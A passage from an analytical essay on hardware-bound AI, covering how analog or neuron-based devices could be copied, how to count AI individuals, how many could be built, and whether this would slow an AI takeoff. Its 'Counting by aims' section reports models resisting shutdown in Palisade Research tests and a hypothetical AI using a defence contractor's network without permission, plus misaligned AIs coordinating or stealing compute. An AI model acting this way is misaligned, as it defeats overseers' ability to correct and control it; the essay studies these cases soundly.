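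Keeping a digital running total of changes too small for the hardware to write was just as important as correcting the inputs. Without the running total, the score fell back to 30.3 even with the inputs corrected.

These results are probably optimistic. Li and colleagues put only part of the first six of the model's 32 blocks on analog hardware, and they assumed that the separate path had no input errors. The errors they studied came mostly from converting inputs and from the components' coarse steps, and less from fixed differences between chips. Still, the method offers a plausible way to mass-produce the chips, with one large master file for all of them and a small correction for each.

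### When the chip did the learning

All of these methods start from a master file. Hinton's proposal has no such file, because the device learns in place and what it learns is stored only in its own conductances. A chip loaded from a master file can gradually approach the same condition, because the file doesn't include anything the chip learns afterwards.

People disagree about how hard it would be to extract that knowledge. Those who consider it a modest engineering problem can point to equipment that chips already have, since a circuit that checks weights while writing them can also read them later. Even without such a circuit, an engineer with access to a crossbar's inputs and outputs could switch on one input at a time and record the outputs. Each measurement gives every weight attached to that input, so a layer with 4,096 inputs takes 4,096 measurements. With a few access points between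 layers, the engineer could read a deep network one section at a time.

If that failed, a developer could distil the chip's behaviour into a digital network. Distillation is slow, but the developer would have to do it only once. The network would then serve as the master copy for every later chip, so those chips would not need to be trained individually.

However, circuits for reading weights take up space and power, so a designer aiming for the efficiency of a brain has reason to leave them out. The readings may also mislead. In *Hinton*, a post and discussion about Hinton's talk, the LessWrong user the gears to ascension (2023) explains Hinton's reasoning that a system that has learned to use its own errors won't perform the same way if someone copies only its internal state. Measurements by Filippeschi and colleagues support this on a small scale, since weights read one at a time did not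 add up to what the cells did together. Their estimates of the weights became twice as precise when they interpreted the readings with a physical model of the chip, but their array had only 256 cells, and doing the same for billions would be a much larger job.

An experiment from the 1990s shows that an exact copy of a device's settings can fail to reproduce its ability. Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit on a reprogrammable chip. The algorithm tried random configurations, kept those that best distinguished a low tone from a high one, and altered them at random for the next round. The winning circuit relied on physical peculiarities of that piece of silicon, and some of its cells affected the result without any wired path to the output. Its configuration was a digital file that anyone could copy exactly. When Thompson loaded the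 file into a different part of the chip, the circuit worked less well, but a short further run of evolution repaired it.

The gears to ascension expects something similar for analog AI. An engineer would scan the chip, use a trained program to convert the scan into settings for another chip, and then let the copy learn from the original. The copy would not be exact, but it might be better than distillation alone could produce. This seems the most plausible view, because an imperfect copy may still work far better than a blank chip.

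There is also reason to doubt that physics forbids copying outright. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* reviews a mathematical result showing that an idealised analog machine with infinitely precise quantities could compute things no digital computer can, but loses that advantage if it must also tolerate small disturbances, as every real machine must. This supports Kleiner's epistemic reading of mortal computation, on which a close enough measurement of the device would let someone run its computation elsewhere. The theorem does not establish how much effort that measurement would take, and for living tissue it might be enormous.

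Developers may also decide never to build uncopyable machines. A commenter on the same LessWrong post argued that giving up copying would make sense only if analog chips were several orders of magnitude cheaper. The gears to ascension largely agreed and added that most of the benefit comes from computing where the weights are stored, which doesn't require a chip to learn in place. The flash cluster already computes this way, using weights loaded from a file.

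### Masks and keys

Some hardware-bound AI is easy to replicate because its makers control how the model is bound to the hardware. The Canadian company Taalas announced a chip called HC1 in February 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*). Its circuitry contains the weights of one small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* explains that the chip can't run any other model.

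Ordinary manufacturing is enough to make another HC1. According to Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026), the weights are in mask ROM, a kind of memory whose contents the factory sets with the masks that print the circuit. The same masks print the same weights on every chip. Because those weights are digital, no chip needs its own training or calibration. Taalas lost some quality by storing the weights as 3-bit and 6-bit numbers, but the loss is the same on every chip.

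This kind of binding mainly burdens whoever wants a new model. heise online reported that a team of 24 people spent 30 million dollars developing HC1, and Futurum puts the time from a finished model to a chip design at two months. Owners can still adjust an HC1 with low-rank adapters, but these are files, so whatever the adapters add is as easy to copy as any other data. The approach has attracted serious investment. AMD (2026) announced in August that it had agreed to buy Taalas, and DQ Channels' *AMD acquires Taalas to sharpen its AI inference edge* reports that the purchase is complete.

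A cryptographic lock instead ties encrypted weights to a key inside one chip. Trejo Pizzo's design includes a circuit of a type that derives such a key from random differences between components, so the variation that makes an analog network hard to move would also identify the chip. But the lock doesn't change the underlying weights, which would work just as well on another chip once decrypted. The developer, or a government that can compel the developer, can therefore remove the restriction for a million chips as easily as for one.

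### The price of one more copy

The cost of copying can be anything from almost nothing to the full cost of training. Let $T$ be the cost of training one device from scratch, $M$ the one-time cost of obtaining a usable master, and $k$ the cost of loading and correcting each copy. Leaving aside the cost of the chips themselves, supplying $N$ trained devices costs

$$M+kN$$

with copying and $TN$ without it. Copying is cheaper once $N$ exceeds $M/(T-k)$, provided that $k$ is less than $T$.

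IBM's simulation gives a rough idea of $k$ for analog chips. The original digital training used 50,000 pictures and the later training on the device used 1,000 or 2,500, with about 100 passes through each set, so the work per device was 2 to 5% of the original training. The later training taught the network a new and simpler task, so this is only a loose guide to the work needed for an exact copy. At 5%, a thousand devices would take as much work as 51 full trainings instead of 1,000, assuming that training the master takes as much work as training one device.

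For language models the share could be far smaller. Li and colleagues trained their adapters for 2,000 steps on passages of 256 tokens. Assuming 100 passages per step, that is about 51 million tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3 on roughly 15 trillion. The correction would then take about one three-hundred-thousandth as much text as the original training. A chip whose conductances drift with age would need periodic recalibration, but a developer could repeat a correction this small every week with little extra computation.

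When a chip has learned in place, $M$ includes the cost of extracting its knowledge. If extraction costs as much as training 100 devices and $k$ is still 5% of $T$, copying becomes cheaper than separate training at the 106th device. A developer planning a few dozen devices would therefore train each one separately, while a developer planning a million would pay for extraction. This means that planning a very large population gives developers a reason to solve the copying problem.

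Extraction might also fail, or produce copies too poor to use. Each new device would then have to learn from an older one, and $k$ would approach $T$, as it does for people, who spend many years at school however much their teachers know. Extraction is most likely to fail with living tissue. With a factory-made analog chip, it would probably fail only if the developer deliberately left out the circuits that read the weights, and a developer who later wanted more copies could put them back in the next version.

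## Is one device one mind?

A limit on the number of devices limits the number of AIs only if each device holds one AI. Most ways of binding an AI to its hardware would still let one device work on many separate tasks, as a digital chip does. The exception is a device that keeps changing its own weights as it works, which is probably a single mind however many people use it.

The right count also depends on what it is for. An employer who replaces a hundred clerks gets the same result from one fast system as from a hundred slow ones, so the effect on jobs depends on the number of human-equivalent workers. The speed of a takeoff depends on research effort, including the researchers' speed and ability. A hundred researchers can't finish a proof a hundred times sooner if each step builds on the one before, but one who thinks a hundred times faster could. The risk from misalignment depends on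 the number of separate decision-makers, meaning systems that choose actions in pursuit of their own aims. A thousand instances may act as one opponent if they share the same aims and can coordinate, but may get in each other's way if their aims conflict.

### Many conversations on one chip

One chip can serve many of the railway company's passengers, since every conversation uses the same weights. Reading the weights from memory takes longer than doing the arithmetic for a single token, so the chip usually reads them once and computes the next token for each conversation in a batch.

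Only the context differs between conversations. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains how a language model keeps track of that context. For every token it processes, the model computes pairs of number lists called keys and values. A value holds information about that point in the text, and its key works like an index entry that the model uses to find the value when processing later tokens. The chip stores these pairs in a KV cache, and each conversation has its own.

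A conversation can also move between chips. One passenger's first question might go to a server in New York, the second to Texas and the third to California. The operator could send the cache along, but that takes a lot of memory and bandwidth, so operators usually send the text of the conversation and the new server processes it again, a step engineers call pre-filling. If both servers run the same model, the rebuilt cache is almost identical to the old one.

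A different model can't use the old cache, because the keys and values work only with the weights that produced them. Beckmann and Butlin give the example of a couplet in which Claude had to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Researchers found the word "rabbit" represented inside the model before it had begun the second line. If another model took over after the words "His hunger", it would receive those words but not the plan to end on "rabbit", and might end the line with "habit" instead.

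### Which of these is the AI?

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that users talk to "quasi-agents", systems with something like beliefs and desires. Beckmann and Butlin set out the four candidates he considers for the individual.

The mind could be the model itself, the mathematical function that the weights define. But a function is abstract and doesn't have to be running anywhere. It also doesn't change during a conversation, and the same model behaves so differently in different contexts that no single character fits it.

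A physical instance is a particular piece of hardware running the model for some period, so it at least has a location. However, if each physical instance counts as one AI, the passenger whose questions went to three servers spoke to three AIs. Each of them would also be holding hundreds of unconnected conversations, and might behave no more consistently than the model does.

Chalmers avoids both problems with the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* recounts his comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which is real enough to fill even though no single machine holds it. But a chatbot service may switch models partway through a conversation, for instance from a standard model to one that reasons at length, and this ends the virtual instance. Chalmers therefore prefers the thread, a series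 of virtual instances that each continue the conversation from the last. He compares this to the television series *Severance*, in which office workers have separate memories for work and home, so two threads share one body.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all four. He argues that little besides the transcript connects one step of the computation with the next, which is too little to make a lasting individual. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the cache carries far more than the transcript does. When Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, has read 100 tokens and processes the next, it can draw on

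$$8\ \text{heads}\times80\ \text{layers}\times100\ \text{earlier tokens}=64{,}000$$

separate links to what came before, each carrying 128 numbers. Because a change of model replaces all of this, they prefer the virtual instance to the thread.

They also propose counting by persona, a stable character that a model adopts. In one version, a new mind begins when the model changes character during a conversation, say from a helpful assistant to a being that claims to be conscious. In another, all conversations in which a model plays the same character belong to one mind. Beckmann and Butlin consider the evidence preliminary. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) cautions that finding what controls a trait such as sycophancy doesn't show where one mind ends and another begins.

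Suppose the railway company uses 20 servers. Its ten thousand simultaneous conversations then involve one model, 20 physical instances and ten thousand virtual instances. If the chatbot is the same polite assistant to everyone, the conversations may involve only one persona. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds the question of where the AI is located interesting but unproductive. Anyone who needs a count can instead choose a unit that suits their purpose.

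### Counting by role

Derek Shiller's *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) forecasts how many AI systems will have enough mind-like traits, such as stable goals and a consistent personality, to be plausible candidates for moral concern. Shiller considers estimating the number of individuals, the amount of computation they perform, their welfare or their influence on society. Measuring total computation avoids the problem of deciding what counts as one individual, but someone still has to interpret the total. Welfare is even harder to estimate, because it depends on the internal workings of future systems and on disputed theories of what makes a life go well.

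Shiller mainly counts individuals, which he defines by the roles they fill for people. If one model on one cluster of chips acts as a virtual friend to a hundred people, he counts a hundred individuals. This lets him estimate their number from the likely demand for each kind of product, without deciding which hardware corresponds to which individual.

Shiller's median estimates are 4.8 million digital minds in 2030, 253 million in 2035 and 1.34 billion in 2050. The mean for 2035 is 2.5 billion, about ten times the median, because a few unlikely scenarios contain enormous populations. Most of the products don't exist yet, and Shiller says a 95% interval would span several orders of magnitude. He expects people's interest in such systems to limit their number more than computing power does.

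The number of roles is a poor guide to how much hardware they need. Shiller assumes that a virtual friend is active for six hours a week. A week has 168 hours, so 28 friends could take turns using the capacity that one continuously running mind of the same size would need. Active hours also matter for jobs, since a million AI secretaries who each work ten minutes a day replace far fewer people than a million who work all day.

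### Counting by aims

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) need a unit that the law can hold responsible. They imagine a household in 2030 that asks Claude to improve its internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, which work with models from other companies, and one of the AIs uses a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time FBI agents visit, some of the AIs no longer exist. It isn't obvious whether the original Claude and its copies were one agent or eighteen.

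Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identity from thick identity. Thin identity means tracing an action to a responsible human. Thick identity means sorting AIs into lasting units with coherent goals, so that penalties can change the behaviour of the AI that acted. They illustrate thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna for Betty's acts won't deter Betty. If each twin is satisfied whenever either gets her way, the law must treat them as one agent, because punishing only one leaves the other free to continue.

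Copies of an AI could resemble either pair of twins. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which several models resisted being shut down, and resisted more when the prompt warned that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. This suggests that some models may treat the survival of other copies as a partial substitute for their own, though the warning also raised the idea of self-preservation.

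The proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. A managing AI would hold a digital key that authorises the company's actions, and could give others limited permissions, such as letting one copy spend up to 100 dollars. Since AIs need money and computing power for almost any goal, the managers would have reason to share control only with AIs whose goals matched their own. Companies that chose badly would lose their resources and fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to behave as coherent agents, so courts would not have to settle what an AI is.

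No A-corps exist to test this prediction, and it depends on whether managers can recognise which other AIs share their goals. A register of companies would also miss an AI that stole computing power and stayed outside the system, which is the case that matters most for misalignment. But counting by aims doesn't require the register, and it might count a million copies of one misaligned model as a single decision-maker and a thousand devices that each learned separately as a thousand.

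### Taking turns on one device

Some hardware-bound devices only store weights and keep the context of each task in ordinary digital memory. Such a device can put one task aside, load the context of another and return to the first later. Taalas's HC1 chip, for example, has the weights of Llama 3.1 8B in its circuitry and produces 17,000 tokens a second. At ten tokens a second for each conversation, it could keep

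$$\frac{17{,}000}{10}=1{,}700$$

conversations going. The chip would be as bound to its weights as a chip can be, and it would still run 1,700 virtual instances.

The practical difficulty is memory. For every token, Llama 3.1 8B stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each for 8 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 65,536 numbers in total. At two bytes a number, a conversation of 1,000 tokens takes up about 131 megabytes, and 1,700 such conversations take up 223 gigabytes, most of which would have to sit in separate memory. If the chip wrote ten tokens for each conversation before moving on, it would go through all 1,700 every second and have to load 223 gigabytes a second. If it wrote 100 tokens at a time, the loading rate would fall to 22 gigabytes a second, but each user would wait about ten seconds between bursts of text. These figures are illustrative. The extra memory is an ordinary product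 that needs no training.

If the conversations were with Shiller's virtual friends, each active for six hours a week, the chip could serve 28 times as many people, or about 48,000, provided they spread their visits evenly. Counting by role gives 48,000 individuals on one device. Counting human-equivalent workers, at ten tokens a second each, gives at most 1,700, and fewer if such a small model can't do the work. Counting decision-makers may give one, if all the friends have the same aims.

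Swapping contexts can change a device's character as well as its task. Beckmann and Butlin led the model Qwen 3 32B through a conversation in which it came to present itself as conscious. When they asked who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times. After they altered the stored keys and values for its earlier replies, without changing the weights or the text, it called itself a "language model" all ten times. One set of weights could therefore run different characters in turn.

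A device that learns as it works has no separate context to remove, so whatever it learns from one passenger changes the conductances it uses with the next. To keep two tasks apart, an engineer would have to read out every changed weight and write in another set each time the device switched tasks. That could take far longer than the work itself. The device could still see many people one after another, but they would all be dealing with the same mind.

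The objections to identifying an AI with its hardware are much weaker for such a device. Conversations on it all alter the same weights, so they aren't isolated from each other. They also can't move intact to a device that learned separately. The second device could read the transcript, but its different weights would produce different internal states, which Beckmann and Butlin would regard as a change to a different mind.

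One mind may still do the work of many people. For example, an analog device that learned continuously and thought a hundred times faster than a person could do the work of up to a hundred people, though it would still be a single decision-maker.

Users can sometimes share a device even if it learns on the job. A designer could fix most of the weights and confine new learning to a low-rank adapter in digital memory, with a separate adapter for each user. The device would then load a user's adapter along with the context. Whether sharing is possible depends on where the device stores what it learns, and the main designs differ on this.

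| Design | Where changes go during work | Separate virtual instances on one device |
|---|---|---|
| Digital chip with a cryptographic lock | Digital memory | Many |
| Chip with weights fixed in its circuitry | Digital memory | Many |
| Analog chip loaded from a master file | Digital memory | Many, if the model fits on one chip |
| Analog chip that learned in place, then stopped | Digital memory, if the designer provides it | Many |
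| Analog chip that keeps learning in place | Its own conductances | One |
| Living tissue | Connections between cells | One |

The instance count is lower when a model doesn't fit on one chip. The flash-memory cluster needed all 16 of its analog chips to hold Llama 3 8B, though its digital processors could in principle have kept many conversations separate.

Hinton's mortal computer could belong in either of the rows for chips that learn in place. A developer could let each device learn until it was competent, then freeze its conductances and use it for as many tasks as its speed and memory allowed. The frozen device could then improve with experience only through what it kept in digital memory. A developer who mainly wanted more workers might accept that, and the number of devices would then be a poor guide to how many tasks they could do at once.

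## How many hardware-bound AIs could be built and trained?

The number of hardware-bound AIs depends on how many devices factories make, how many of these devices developers can train, and how long each one lasts. Computers that contain living neurons are the clearest example today, and they probably number in the hundreds. If capable devices became as cheap as phones, there could be billions, though training that many would take years.

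### The slower of two rates

Suppose factories build $B$ devices a year, developers can train $R$ a year, and each trained device works for $L$ years. The population then settles at

$$N=L\times\min(B,R)$$

The number of working devices that can be added each year is limited by the build rate or the training rate, whichever is lower, because an untrained device does no work. The training rate is $R=S/\tau$, where $S$ is the number of training places and $\tau$ is the number of years each device spends in one. A training place is whatever one device needs while it learns, such as a test rig, a supply of examples and perhaps a teacher.

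As an illustration with invented figures, a factory builds 1 million devices a year and each lasts five years. Developers have 50,000 training places, and training takes three months. Each place can take four devices a year, so developers train 200,000 a year and the population settles at

$$5\times\min(1{,}000{,}000,\ 200{,}000)=1{,}000{,}000$$

Without the training limit, the population would level off at 5 million after five years. It would grow by the same amount each year until the first devices wore out, after which new devices would only replace old ones.

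A second factory would not increase the number of trained devices in this example, since 800,000 of the million devices built each year already go untrained. More training places would help until there were 250,000, enough for the factory's whole output. Shorter training would also help. If engineers copied a master onto each device and then needed only 5% of the three months to correct it, as IBM's simulation loosely suggests, the original 50,000 places could handle 4 million devices a year, and the factory would become the limit.

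Five years is a reasonable lifespan for a chip, since Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an Nvidia AI chip at three to six years. The example counts the five years from the end of training, but a device may also age while it learns, which leaves a working life of $L-\tau$. For a chip that lasts five years, this lowers the population only from 1 million to 950,000. For a device that lasts six months and takes three months to train, it halves the population, and a device that takes longer to train than it lasts would never do any work.

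The model counts devices, some of which could handle many tasks at once.

### Devices that teach

The number of training places need not stay fixed if trained devices can teach new ones. Hinton expects distillation between devices to be slow, but every pupil that finishes can become a teacher, so the number of places grows with the population. If a fraction $f$ of the trained devices each teach $k$ others at a time, and a course lasts $\tau$ years, then after $t$ years an initial population $N_0$ has grown to

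$$N(t)=N_0\,(1+fk)^{t/\tau}$$

as long as there are enough new devices to teach and few old ones have worn out. If a tenth of the devices each teach ten others for three months, $fk$ is 1 and the population doubles every quarter. From 1,000 devices, it reaches 256,000 after eight doublings, or two years. The factory in the example builds 250,000 devices a quarter, so from then on there are more than enough teachers for every new device.

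The table compares this with the 50,000 fixed places. The comparison assumes the factory builds devices to order, so no untrained devices are in stock when the teachers catch up.

| End of year | Trained devices, 50,000 fixed places | Trained devices, devices teach devices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 16,000 |
| 2 | 400,000 | 256,000 |
| 3 | 600,000 | 1.3 million |
| 5 | 1 million | 3.3 million |
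| 7 | 1 million | 5 million |

Teaching limits the population for the first two years, and the factory limits it after that. If the factory ran at full speed from the start and stored the surplus, the population could keep doubling well into the third year, and more than twice as many devices would be at work by the end of that year.

These results depend heavily on the length of the course. If training took two years instead of three months, the population would double only every two years. The factory would also build 2 million devices during each course, so the teachers would need eleven doublings instead of eight to catch up. That would take at least 22 years, and probably longer, because the early devices would be wearing out.

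Errors could also build up as pupils become teachers. If each device performed 98% as well as its teacher, the eighth generation would be about 85% as good as the originals. Developers could reduce this loss by training pupils on real examples as well as having them imitate their teachers, and some pupils might then outperform their teachers.

A developer that already had a capable digital model might avoid the slow start by using copies of it as teachers. At one copy per pupil, teaching the factory's whole output would take 250,000 copies. OpenAI could probably run several million instances at once in October 2025. With digital teachers, the factory's output would limit the number of trained AIs from the first quarter.

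### What factories make now

Manufacturers already make many more digital AI chips than the number in the example. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100-equivalents, about 65.5% of the total for the five suppliers it covers. Google shipped 976,000, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei together shipped 579,000. The five suppliers' total was 4.5 million for the quarter, equivalent to 18 million a year.

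These figures measure computing capacity, not the number of chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that most of Nvidia's AI revenue now came from the B300, a newer chip that counts as more than one H100. There were therefore fewer physical Nvidia chips than H100 equivalents.

If factories switched all of this production to hardware-bound devices, and each device took as much manufacturing as one H100 and lasted five years, the population would level off at 90 million. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that each H100-equivalent running GPT-5 at OpenAI did the work of about 15 people. If each hardware-bound device did the work of one person, the same factories would support a workforce about one-fifteenth as large as the digital one.

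Electricity would be less of a constraint. The world's AI hardware needs over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder. If each device used the thirty watts Hinton hoped for, 10 gigawatts would run about 330 million devices. Factories would take more than 18 years to make that many at the rate above, and the early ones would have worn out by then.

Analog AI chips, the kind Hinton had in mind, are at a much earlier stage. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* describes renewed interest in analog computers, partly because AI uses so much energy. But the hardware is still small. The flash-memory cluster described earlier needed 16 chips for one language model, and they did not learn in place.

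Factories already make flash memory in huge quantities, so the flash chips suggest how far production could expand. Phones alone use a great deal of it. IDC (2026), a market research firm, counted 1.26 billion smartphones shipped in 2025. If each has 128 gigabytes of flash memory and each memory cell stores three bits, one phone has about 340 billion cells and a year's phones have $4.3\times10^{20}$. At two cells per weight, that many cells could make the following.

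| Weights in each device | Cells in each device | Devices a year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, as in Llama 3 8B | 16 billion | 27 billion |
| 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 215 million |
| 100 trillion, roughly the number of connections in a human brain | 200 trillion | 2 million |

This calculation is only an illustration. Phone memory isn't wired for analog arithmetic, and each device would also need converters and other circuits that could cost more than the memory cells. But phones use only part of the world's flash memory. The calculation mainly suggests that the maximum number of devices depends on how large a network must be to do useful work, which nobody knows for hardware that learns in place.

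### Computers made of living neurons

The CL1, a computer sold by the Melbourne company Cortical Labs, is already hardware-bound in the strictest sense. It contains about 200,000 human neurons, grown on a glass chip with electrodes that stimulate the cells and record their responses. The company's founder, Hon Weng Chong, explains in *Living computers* (Frazis, 2026) that the neurons keep learning for as long as they are in use. Training therefore never produces a finished set of weights that someone could save.

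Cortical Labs has made few of these machines. Slashdot's *World-First Biocomputing Platform Hits the Market* reported a first batch of 115 units, due to ship in summer 2025 for 35,000 dollars each, or 20,000 dollars each in racks of 30. By March 2026 the company had 120 units running in a Melbourne data centre, according to Information Age's *This Melbourne data centre runs on human brain cells*, and it planned to install about 1,000 in Singapore. The Next Web's *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* reported that the Singapore site had one rack of 20 units when the partners showed it to guests in August.

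Growing the neurons takes about three months. *Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team from Cortical Labs and Honda grew 26 cultures. They turned stem cells into young neurons over 30 to 40 days and froze them. They later thawed the cells, placed them on chips and let them mature for another 60 days. Because the young neurons can be frozen, a manufacturer could keep a stock and start new cultures when needed. Chong says that cultures show electrical activity after two or three weeks, but Zhou and colleagues waited 60 days before testing theirs.

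The training was much shorter. Each culture controlled an agent that searched for food on a six-by-six grid. The frequency of the electrical pulses indicated to the culture whether the smell of food was strongest to the left, straight ahead, or to the right or behind. A computer counted the neurons' signals in three regions of the chip, and the most active region determined whether the agent turned left, turned right or moved forward. The culture received regular bursts of pulses after a good move and random pulses after a bad one.

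In the main learning test, each culture played five rounds of 30 moves, with two-minute rests between rounds. With the best pulse settings, a move and its feedback took 6 to 12 seconds, so the test lasted roughly 25 to 40 minutes. In the top 1% of configurations, the share of moves that matched the smell rose from 39% in the first round to 53% in the last, compared with 33% for random choice. Chips without cells showed almost no improvement. The cultures also beat a small digital network trained on the same number of moves, though the network did better when it had up to 200 times as many.

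Growing one of these devices takes thousands of times longer than training it, partly because the task is so simple. A culture that had to learn a job would need far more training.

The team also spent more than 4,000 hours trying about 1,300 combinations of pulse settings before settling on 12 that worked reliably. Developers may not have to repeat this search for every device, because the settings also produced learning in cultures that the team hadn't used to find them. But each new culture still had to learn the task.

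Keeping a population of these machines running also means replacing their neurons as they die. Cortical Labs says on its product page that a CL1 keeps its neurons alive for up to six months, while Chong told Information Age that the company had kept cells alive for 500 days. If cultures last six months, the thousand machines planned for Singapore would need 2,000 new ones a year, with about 330 maturing at any moment. If they last 500 days, the machines would need about 730 a year. Owners can refill a machine with new neurons, but the new culture won't have any of the old one's training.

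Switching a CL1 to other work is also slower than loading a new model onto a digital chip. Futurism's *Spine Chilling*, citing The Register, reports that the company takes about a week to prepare its machines for each job because customers need particular cells and a suitable physical environment.

Other companies grow organoids, which are small pieces of brain tissue. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* reports that organoids on the Swiss company FinalSpark's remote platform can stay active for up to about 100 days. The platform holds 16 at a time, while National Geographic's *Scientists want to build 'living' computers* reports that the company's facility incubates thousands. If both figures describe the same operation, connecting the tissue to electronics may limit production more than growing it does.

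Uneven quality is another difficulty. *Neuromorphic Devices and Computing for Sensing, Memory, and Control*, a 2026 review, lists the consistency of cultures and the reproducibility of experiments among the field's unsolved problems. If a fifth of cultures failed to learn, for example, a developer would have to grow and train 25% more to supply the same number of working devices.

All of these machines have far fewer neurons than a human brain. Chong estimates that a brain has around 50 to 60 billion, so the thousand CL1s planned for Singapore would together contain less than 0.5% as many. Matching one brain would take at least 250,000 machines, which would cost 5 billion dollars at the price for full racks. Chong doubts that the number of neurons matters as much as how they are organised, and his company has moved to smaller cultures because they are cheaper and easier to replicate. Bloomberg's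 *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) described the technology as years or decades away from challenging mainstream computing.

### Could the cap be too high to matter?

Today's small numbers may be a poor guide to the eventual cap. Hinton imagined mortal computers as cheap consumer goods. In a talk at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, he reportedly said that people might grow the hardware instead of making it in expensive chip factories, and that it might put "something like GPT-3 in your toaster for one dollar" (Tiernan Ray, ZDNet, December 2022; extract in Benzon 2022). He didn't expect mortal computers to replace digital ones for work that needs exact results, such as keeping bank accounts.

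At a dollar each, a billion devices would cost as much as 50,000 CL1s. Hinton said that every phone built this way would have to start as a "baby cell phone" and learn to be a phone. But if devices can teach each other as quickly as in the example above, the need for teaching would not limit the population for long. If factories made hardware-bound devices at the rate they made phones in 2025, and each lasted five years, the population would settle at 6.3 billion. If the number of trained devices started at 1,000 and doubled every quarter, teaching would catch up with the factories after 19 doublings, in less than five years.

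Humans are the best evidence that separate education doesn't keep a population small. Theirs takes about two decades, yet roughly 130 million people are born each year, and with a working life of 45 years after their education, the production model gives

$$45\times130\text{ million}\approx5.9\text{ billion}$$

workers. This isn't far from the number of working-age adults alive today. At 20 years each, the same births require 2.6 billion training places, and families and schools have provided most of them by growing along with the number of children. A long education therefore need not reduce the eventual population, provided that the number of places can grow and people live long enough to use what they learn.

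Growth is slow when each new individual has to be taught separately. Even at its fastest, in the 1960s, the human population took about three decades to double. The devices in the example double 120 times as fast, but only because the example assumes they can be trained in three months. Nobody has shown that an analog device could learn a skilled job from another device in that time. If training took as long as a human education, a chip that lasts five years would fail before finishing it.

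The objection also assumes that a capable device would need no more hardware than a phone. If each device needed as many connections as a human brain, the flash memory that goes into phones each year would be enough for only about 2 million devices, or 10 million in use at once if each lasted five years. If each needed a trillion connections, about a billion could be in use. Billions of one-dollar devices in toasters would not amount to billions of skilled workers, because each might do little more than hold a conversation.

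Hardware-bound devices would also have to compete for factory capacity with other products that use the same parts. IDC forecast that a memory shortage would cut phone shipments to 1.1 billion in 2026, the lowest in more than a decade (Popal and Jeronimo, 2026, *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13% in 2026*). If an established industry can run short of a standard component, makers of a new kind of device probably couldn't count on phone-scale production at first, even if the eventual cap were high.

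## Would a device cap slow an AI takeoff?

A device cap would probably slow a takeoff if all AI were hardware-bound, mainly because improvements would take years to reach every device. The cap would matter less if a shortage of computing power for experiments were already limiting research. The delay could end as soon as hardware-bound researchers designed a capable AI that runs on ordinary digital chips.

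The argument for a fast takeoff is that once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, they can produce better AI systems, which then do the research faster. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines the case in which all the progress comes from software, meaning training methods, network designs, data and the programs around a model. Software could improve very suddenly because developers can install it on chips they already own.

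Copying helps such a takeoff in three ways. It provides a large workforce on the day training ends, upgrades every worker at once, and makes it possible to move them all onto AI research.

### What copying contributes

The chips that trained a digital model can run hundreds of thousands or millions of copies as soon as training ends, whereas hardware-bound AI researchers would start as a small group. In the earlier example of devices teaching one another, 1,000 devices became only 16,000 in a year with a three-month course. The digital head start would be smaller if, as Ord argues, the first AI researchers had to reason at great length. In Eth and Davidson's example, ten million such AI researchers would do the work of only a few thousand people until the cost fell.

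Upgrades can spread through a digital workforce within hours. devrandom's *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* points out that copies have identical weights, so a developer can retrain one copy, perhaps every hour, and send the change to all of them. In a commenter's scenario, millions of instances do their ordinary jobs, and any that meets something new or difficult sends a few kilobytes of text to a central group of a few thousand chips. Those chips keep training the model and send out small updates, so almost no instance is more than a few hours behind.

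Another commenter objects that training a model on one task often makes it worse at others, so a developer couldn't merge a million separately trained versions without loss. Central training mostly avoids that problem, since only one version is learning. A more serious worry in the same discussion is that identical copies share blind spots. A million of them might miss a solution that a more varied group would find, and devices that learned separately would probably be more varied.

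A digital developer can switch chips from answering customers' questions to running research agents within minutes. But a hardware-bound device that has learned to sell railway tickets would have to learn research first. This difference would shrink if developers trained every device broadly, as the makers of today's language models do with their models.

Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), written for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during that year, depends on all three. Dean expects that by the end of 2027 a leading developer could run about 1 million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power. His table lists 600,000 copies processing 430 tokens a second each, which is about 40% of the output of the million copies.

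Dean's developer can also run fewer copies at higher speed. He calculates that 1,000 of the specialised chips he imagines for 2027 could run either 440,000 copies of a very large model at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The faster copies would produce far fewer tokens in total but would be better for work that must be done step by step.

The hardware side of the forecast has held up well so far. Dean expected the world to have 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million. But the million copies also depend on a large improvement in software. In the forecast, the best model shrinks from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion during 2027, while its ability rises from that of a typical human researcher to far beyond any human's. Dean says this part of the forecast assumes the scenario's rapid progress,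 so it can't be evidence that such progress will happen.

### How the feedback works

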